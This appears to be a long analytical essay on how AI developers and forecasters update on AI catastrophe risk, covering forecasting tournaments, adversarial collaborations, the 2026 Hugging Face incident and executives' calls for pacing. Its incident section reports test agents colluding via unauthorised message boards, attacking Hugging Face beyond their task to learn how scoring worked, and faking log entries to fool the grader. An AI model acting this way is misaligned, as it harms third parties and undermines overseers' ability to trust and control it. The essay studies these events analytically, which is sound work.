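A company's denial is poor evidence of what it believes if it would issue the denial whatever it believed. Suppose an outsider in 1995 saw a 50% chance that the coalition's advisers accepted the greenhouse theory and a 50% chance that they rejected it. The outsider also expected a public denial in 90% of cases if they accepted it and in every case if they rejected it. Hearing the denial should lower the outsider's estimate that they accepted it only from 50% to about 47%.

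A company's warning can be weak evidence when the company benefits from giving it. DuPont's warnings about ozone after 1988 were accurate, but they also helped to sell its substitutes for CFCs. Amodei's appeal for a slowdown in 2026 can be weak evidence for the same reason.

Internal documents are more revealing, but outsiders usually get them years later, through the courts. Spending is often visible sooner. For an AI developer, the equivalent of DuPont's research on substitutes would be the money and computing power it devotes to controlling models more dangerous than any it has built.

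### What made the difference

Shared liability brought companies together in the CFC, nuclear and oil industries. Regulators could not tell one producer's chlorine from another's in the stratosphere, one operator's accident could close everyone's reactors, and a carbon tax would hit every oil company. But a shared threat can unite companies behind denial as easily as behind safety. The CFC producers formed a lobby group against regulation in 1980, and the Global Climate Coalition remained one throughout its existence.

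The harm was also easier to measure in the industries that changed. Instruments recorded how much ozone had been lost, and reactor operators could count shutdowns and measure radiation doses long before anyone died. In 1995 it was still hard to separate human-caused warming from natural variation, so the Global Climate Coalition could dispute the human share.

The biggest difference among the three industries was the cost of the alternative. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and the largest producers stood to profit from replacing them. Reactors that were run carefully also ran more of the time. Oil and coal companies had no comparable substitute to sell, and Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder for this reason. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and these are famous partly because their outcomes were so clear.

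AI developers face some of the same conditions, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But nobody can measure progress towards a loss of control as NASA's panel measured ozone. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added safeguards against biological weapons based on evidence that none of them considered conclusive. They would probably need much stronger evidence to accept a pause in training more capable models, because the safeguards let them keep selling their models and a pause would not.

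## Experiments in getting people who disagree to share evidence

DuPont's managers had both new evidence and new profits to consider, so historians still argue about which changed the company's position. An experiment can remove most of the financial motive. Researchers recruit people who disagree, pay them to argue, and record their beliefs before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, has run two such experiments on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

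### The persuasion tournament

The Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war or engineered diseases. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them.

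Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament whose organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. They instead paid participants for arguments that persuaded others, for accurate forecasts of nearer events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other people would predict.

The two groups still ended far apart on AI. The median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance at about 2%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg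 and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants sought confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result is likely to prove them wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. But people who reason perfectly from different priors could also have kept disagreeing, since the participants mostly traded arguments about public information.

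The format probably made persuasion harder. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the discussion covered 59 questions and that none of the experts he noticed had substantial knowledge of machine learning. His main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the other person began to think the problem might be solvable. Another participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the argument had faded from memory. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

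Estimates can also depend on whether organisers ask for odds or a percentage. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds. An Institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Still, two executives' estimates could differ partly because one gave odds and the other a percentage.

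### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the clearest failure is that everyone underestimated AI. That July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of AI models, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

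If an outsider had initially thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better, the Olympiad result alone would raise the outsider's confidence in the experts from 50% to 79%, because it has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in their favour. The other three results also favour the experts but add less evidence, because all four reflect the same general progress in AI.

Across all the questions the Institute scored, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts had also expected more from climate technology, and they were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

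The Institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-term risk. A developer therefore can't yet settle an argument about catastrophe by pointing to its record of predicting test scores a year ahead. More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

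The sceptics might not change their view of the danger much even if they were wrong about the speed of progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Institute went back to a few participants, and most kept their original views.

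### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some critics blamed the tournament's result on shallow discussion, so the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second attempt, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

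The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the Institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk and paid for the study, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The two groups debated on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where participants had to summarise each other's views.

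| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by less than a tenth in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The debate may have caused little of even that small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4.

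"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy that lasts at least a million years. A disaster that killed billions of people but let the survivors recover would not count. The groups were somewhat closer on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, but their median forecasts were still 32% and 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summaries left out one of the worried group's main points, that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely.

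Unfamiliarity may matter more among AI researchers in general. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But this doesn't show that reading about these ideas would make them more worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

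Much of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically important thinking by 2100. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Two executives with these views could agree that AI is very dangerous and still disagree about whether to delay a model this year.

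The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group thought about the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

### The evaluator's finding

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. For the most promising, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was by 2030 and how much a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk. The organisers then calculated the effect of a "no".

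The strongest crux for bringing the two groups together concerned METR, which was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation in the outside world. These were the median answers:

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
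| Chance of such a finding | 25% | 1% |
| Estimated risk if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Estimated risk if it doesn't | 22.8% | 0.10% |

A positive finding would increase the median sceptic's estimate tenfold but leave the median worried participant's at 25%. Some of the worried group thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. One thought the two effects might cancel out.

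To calculate how much the crux would reduce disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each worried participant. One typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, started at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If an evaluator reported the abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If no evaluator reported them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that an evaluator would report the abilities, so the expected gap is about one point, or 5%, smaller than at the start.

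So the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap. All of that expected reduction comes from the reassuring outcome. An alarming finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, as it did for the two executives who started at 20% and 1%.

But the 5% figure understates how much an alarming finding could move sceptics, because it is an average that gives most weight to the outcome they expect. After such a finding, the gap between the two groups' medians would barely change in percentage points, from 24.9 to 24, but in log-odds it would fall by 40%, from 5.8 to 3.5. The sceptics would have responded strongly to the evidence, yet at 1% they would still accept a much shorter delay than someone at 25%.

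Any crux will look weak to a person who starts with a very low estimate. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of soon reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. This follows from the rules of probability, however open-minded the person is.

The METR question, in one of its two versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. For many other pairs it made no difference, and a few pairs would expect to end up further apart. One sceptic, James, noted that a model might barely have the three abilities, and that the finding would probably prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

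Two popular subjects of debate mattered little. If AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant would become less worried. Faster economic growth in the United States would typically change neither group's estimate.

The sceptics said that real disasters would affect their views, but less than one might expect. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would estimate the risk at 1.3%. The worried group's answers were unstable. Their median estimate after such events was 37% in a version that allowed about ten minutes, and 17% in a longer version on which people spent about an hour. An early disaster could be a sign of worse to come, or it could shock governments into acting.

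Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics would respond more if superforecasters became worried. A company may therefore give less weight to a warning from a rival's safety team than to a change of mind by one of its own respected researchers, even when the team and the researcher have seen the same evidence.

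### What a company would add

The participants were individuals, and the Institute paid them by the hour and kept them anonymous. Few of them could lose a job, a share sale or a lawsuit by changing a forecast. Leaders of AI companies could lose all three, so they may be harder to persuade than these participants, who hardly changed their forecasts.

The forecasters' task was harder in another respect, because they had mainly published facts to draw on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hold results from unreleased models that could surprise each other. Neither experiment can show how much a rival developer would change its view after seeing such private evidence.

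The forecasters also debated in 2022 and 2023, before AI systems had given many of the practical demonstrations that sceptics wanted. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability isn't the same as an ability to copy itself or avoid shutdown, but it gives sceptics of theoretical arguments more evidence than they had in 2023.

### The death penalty study

People often say that shared evidence makes opponents more extreme, and the usual source is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, a 1979 paper by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They had 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One found that it deterred murder and the other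 found that it didn't.

The experimenters swapped the results for half the students, so each method supported deterrence for some readers and contradicted it for others. Students on both sides thought that the study with the result they liked was better conducted and more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become more hostile.

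The weakness is that the experimenters asked students how much their attitudes had changed since the start, instead of measuring the attitudes before and after. Someone who has just spent an hour finding fault with the other side's study may feel more convinced even if their attitude has not changed.

Later experiments suggest that the way attitude change is measured matters. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues again found people who reported becoming more extreme, but direct comparisons of their attitudes showed little sign of it. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto found a similar pattern in 1997 using research on stereotypes about gay people. The 1979 finding that people rate studies more favorably when the results support their views has held up better than the finding that they become more extreme.

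In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested whether evidence against people's views hardens those views. They ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read, by similar amounts. This is encouraging, but it left the gap between them about as wide as before.

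Evidence can sometimes shift even stubborn beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) builds on earlier work in which a chatbot substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by giving them evidence tailored to their own reasons for believing. The effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human. However, conspiracy theories concern past events and can be checked, while the forecasters were arguing about the rest of the century.

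If researchers at two AI companies say after an exchange that their views have moved closer together or further apart, their impression is poor evidence unless they wrote down their estimates before and after.

### Rival theories of consciousness

Most of the forecasters' cruxes would not resolve until 2030. Rival brain scientists have tried the next step, which is to commit to their predictions, run the test and examine the result together.

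The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, tested two leading theories of consciousness this way. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain widely broadcasts information about it. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters look for it mainly towards the back of the brain. Prominent advocates of each theory agreed in advance what it predicted and what would count as a failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures such as faces and objects.

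The consortium's results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted parts of both theories. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when a picture disappeared as well as when it appeared, but the second burst was mostly missing. Each theory also got some predictions right.

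Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory could argue that the electrodes covered too little of the relevant area, and supporters of workspace theory could argue that viewers had no reason to notice a picture disappearing. In September 2023, after the first results became public, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to the theory itself, so the shared data did little to answer them.

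Leading advocates of both theories put their names to a paper that records their own failed predictions, and both sides now work from the same data. Because they agreed on the predictions in advance, they can still argue about how central each failed prediction was to the theory, but not about what the theory had predicted.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a drawback of this process, drawing on a separate collaboration called INTREPID. Rivals need an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction. If a theory wasn't built for that experiment, its supporters have to add assumptions to get a prediction, so they have little confidence in it. The search for common ground can also lead to tests of side issues. AI developers would face the same problem if one company feared a model that hides its intentions and the other feared terrorists, since a test that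 both accepted might provide only weak evidence about either danger.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom abandon their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave complicated answers. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. These scholars had reputations at stake, so they resemble AI companies more closely than paid forecasters do. But they reported their own changes of mind afterward, as the students did in 1979, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

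## How rival developers read the Hugging Face incident of 2026

The forecasters who debated AI risk in 2022 and 2023 argued mostly about events that had not happened yet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being told to, which gave the industry a real event to argue about. Outside investigators published a detailed account in August, and in September the heads of the largest AI companies announced what they thought the industry should do.

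### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The company meant each agent to work alone. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR with Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system OpenAI used to install software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent became a manager and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments. Others recruited agents with little time left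 and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own tasks but would teach the group something.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code that would prove they had succeeded, but they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. OpenAI's version of the test didn't actually check how a code had been obtained.

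The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries. In the reasoning the investigators read, the agents were always trying to fool the scoring program, not a person.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that they also compromised parts of the company's own research systems.

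### What a rival could learn from the investigation

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A rival would need answers on those three points to judge its own models.

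On the available evidence, a relaxed executive could blame the circumstances. Many tasks were impossible, the safeguards were weaker than usual, and the main model was a prototype. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken the group's requests for instructions. A worried executive could reply that the agents knew they were doing wrong, and that more than 90% of those already using the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. Cotra, one of the investigators, took the worried view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

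Even a detailed account of OpenAI's agents can't show whether another company's models would behave the same way, because the attack could have happened whether the tendency behind it is common to all advanced models or specific to OpenAI's training. Similar incidents at other companies are more informative. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 30% chance that the tendency is common, and that a similar incident at another company would be 80% likely if it is common and 20% likely if it isn't. Learning of such an incident would raise the executive's estimate to 63%.

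Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company.

### What the leaders said in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the incident but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

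Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then a worldwide agreement among governments, depended on other companies and governments.

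OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, backed Amodei within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed the next day. On 15 September Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, and so did Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Their views of the danger and of the remedy differ in different ways:

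| | On the danger | On the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that improves itself could outrun human control; stronger agents could take over the internet | Embedded evaluators now, then common limits on pace |
| Altman | Current safety problems make this a bad time for OpenAI to sell shares | Agrees on pacing; will admit evaluators |
| Musk | Has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20% | "Dario is right" |
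| Hassabis | This is a "critical moment" | Right direction, but the details need work; wants an industry standards body |
| Zuckerberg | Racing towards self-improving AI is the less safe course; power may end up with a few companies | Each company sets its own safe pace and uses independent evaluators |
| Huang | Safety should be a top priority | Companies fix unsafe products themselves and otherwise "run as fast as they can" |

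Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei about more than their public quarrel suggested. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling trust and alignment "the most important capabilities" for telling AI products apart. He supported a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and hadn't asked anyone else to wait. But he objected to acting jointly. He expected users to reject agents that don't do what they ask, and lawsuits to punish companies whose systems cause harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*.

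The argument about users doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident, because the model behind most of the attack was never for sale and no customer could have rejected it. Developers can be sued over such a model, as California's case against OpenAI shows, but only after the damage is done. Zuckerberg's other suggestion fits the problem better. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. But a company that did this alone would fall behind, which is the problem Amodei wanted coordination to solve.

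The leaders who backed Amodei mostly endorsed his remedy. Altman's post accepted the need for pacing but didn't mention the forecast about the internet. Musk's three-word post could refer to any part of the essay. Someone who thought a takeover of the internet very unlikely could have written either post, so these endorsements are much better evidence of agreement about policy than about the danger.

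### Why some agreed and others did not

Amodei's essay shows that an outside investigation of one company can reach the head of another. It links to METR's report where it describes the attacking agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". That description relies on one of the weaker parts of the findings. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that this method may have made the attackers look better coordinated than they were. They also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe the attackers' deceptions too charitably.

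Much of the support for slowing down predates the public evidence, so that evidence can't have created it. In early June, a month before the attack, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development. Altman suggested in late July that developers might have to slow down, and by then more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for deliberate pacing. METR did not publish its report until 26 August.

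Meta also had the same kind of outside evidence as its rivals, since METR's pilot in early 2026 covered it along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. After the pilot, leaders of three of the companies supported slowing down and the leader of the fourth did not.

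The cross-evaluation of 2025 seems to have played no visible part in these reactions. Neither of Amodei's two reasons refers to it. The posts by Altman, Musk and Hassabis don't mention it, nor do the passages of Zuckerberg's post that news outlets quoted. It could still have had an influence without being mentioned, since an executive has little reason to cite a year-old test of obsolete models just after a real attack. It may have made the two companies readier to admit outside evaluators, though nobody has said so.

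Each company's own experience explains the pattern better. OpenAI's researchers told METR that their models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Anthropic had its own incidents and its own figures on how much AI was speeding up its work. Google later reported no significant speed-up, and Hassabis's endorsement was more guarded than Altman's. Musk fits less well, since he has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports that Musk testified earlier in 2026 about fearing a "Terminator outcome".

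Pressure from employees probably affected the timing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei had also signed the employees' petition. Employees see results that outsiders don't, so an executive who responds to their warnings may be learning from them as well as giving in to pressure. Discontent at Google had other causes. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) attributes it to the company's military contract and a feeling of being a step behind competitors.

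The White House was pushing the other way. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill took some risk by contradicting it, which makes their support for pacing slightly more credible. Some members of Congress wanted much more than pacing. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders calling for a full pause and a ban on superintelligence. The companies might have supported a milder plan to head off a harsher law.

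The role of investors is less clear. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that Altman said safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment to go public". Delaying a share sale would be costly if OpenAI needed the money, but Altman also said that the company felt no pressure to sell shares. Anthropic kept preparing for its share sale. Investors could see a call for a slowdown either as a threat to growth or as a boast about the product's power.

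A company's commercial position predicts whether it would resist a common limit. A limit suits companies that are already ahead, and Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is catching up would see the same plan as a way to preserve its rivals' lead, much as Soviet leaders saw an American proposal to freeze missile numbers while the Americans had more. Meta launched Muse only in September, but *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its models had reached the frontier by mid-October and argues that this ended any hope of pacing. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist a limit, because it sells more chips when developers race.

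Google does not fit this explanation well. In July its Gemini models were not among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, yet Hassabis supported Amodei in September. But Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced Hassabis as head of the laboratory in August, and in November called being at the frontier "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Hassabis's post may therefore be better evidence of his own beliefs than of what Google will do.

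Internal evidence and commercial position are hard to separate as explanations, because the company with the most advanced models tends to have both the most alarming data and the most to gain from a freeze. Telling them apart would take an unusual case, such as a leading company that slowed down alone to its clear disadvantage, or a company far behind that asked for limits after seeing its own models misbehave. Anthropic's behaviour isn't such a case, because it opened itself to evaluators unilaterally but made limits on pace depend on others.

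### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Weeks after Amodei claimed that AI was already accelerating its own development, Google DeepMind published findings that challenged the claim. Its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall speed-up in the laboratory's research and rated the risk from such a speed-up as low for now. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. It also reports that the share of changes staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

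Google also tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points per month, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

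If Google had sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic did, its index would have risen by about 0.173 points a month. The actual rate was about a third of the way from Google's old pace to that figure. Google's data therefore look like a modest acceleration or none, though half a year is a short time to detect a change. The comparison is rough because the two indexes contain different tests.

Both findings could be true, since they cover different companies, models and dates. METR included models that Anthropic had not released, and Mowshowitz points out that without them the public record could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A proper comparison of the two companies would require running the same tests on both sets of internal models over the same months.

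Some of the evidence on each side is weak because it rests on people's opinions. Google relied heavily on the opinions of 12 senior leaders and specialists. In May, METR had objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The same objection applies to Google's report and to METR's finding, from informal polls and interviews, that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

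Even people at one organisation can interpret the same number differently. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieved. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

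METR's result is more convincing because it was higher than some of the people involved had expected, which makes it harder to accuse METR of finding what it wanted to find. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Google's leaders described self-improvement differently from its safety report. The week Google released Argon to the public, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors. In late November Kavukcuoglu attributed Google's faster progress to such improvements, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The data may have changed between October and November, but the incentives also differ.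 Talk of self-improvement helps executives who want to show that Google has caught up, while a formal finding of acceleration would bring the company closer to a threshold in its safety framework.

The views of specialists at rival companies may differ less than the companies' documents do. In October, Gladstone AI reported that the specialists it questioned from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments intervened. The people who agreed to talk may have been unusually worried, so this is weak evidence about their colleagues.

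Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is a doubling, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below it. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, but someone equally afraid of runaway AI could look at the same interval and prefer to wait for more data.

### A limit on capability and how to measure it

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They went further than Altman had in his September post by naming an outcome that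 OpenAI would abandon its main goal to avoid.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the actual next three words in a passage probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) would be 25%. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, or 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. It takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on a tester's skill at drawing out what a model can do.

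Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at using computers or solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

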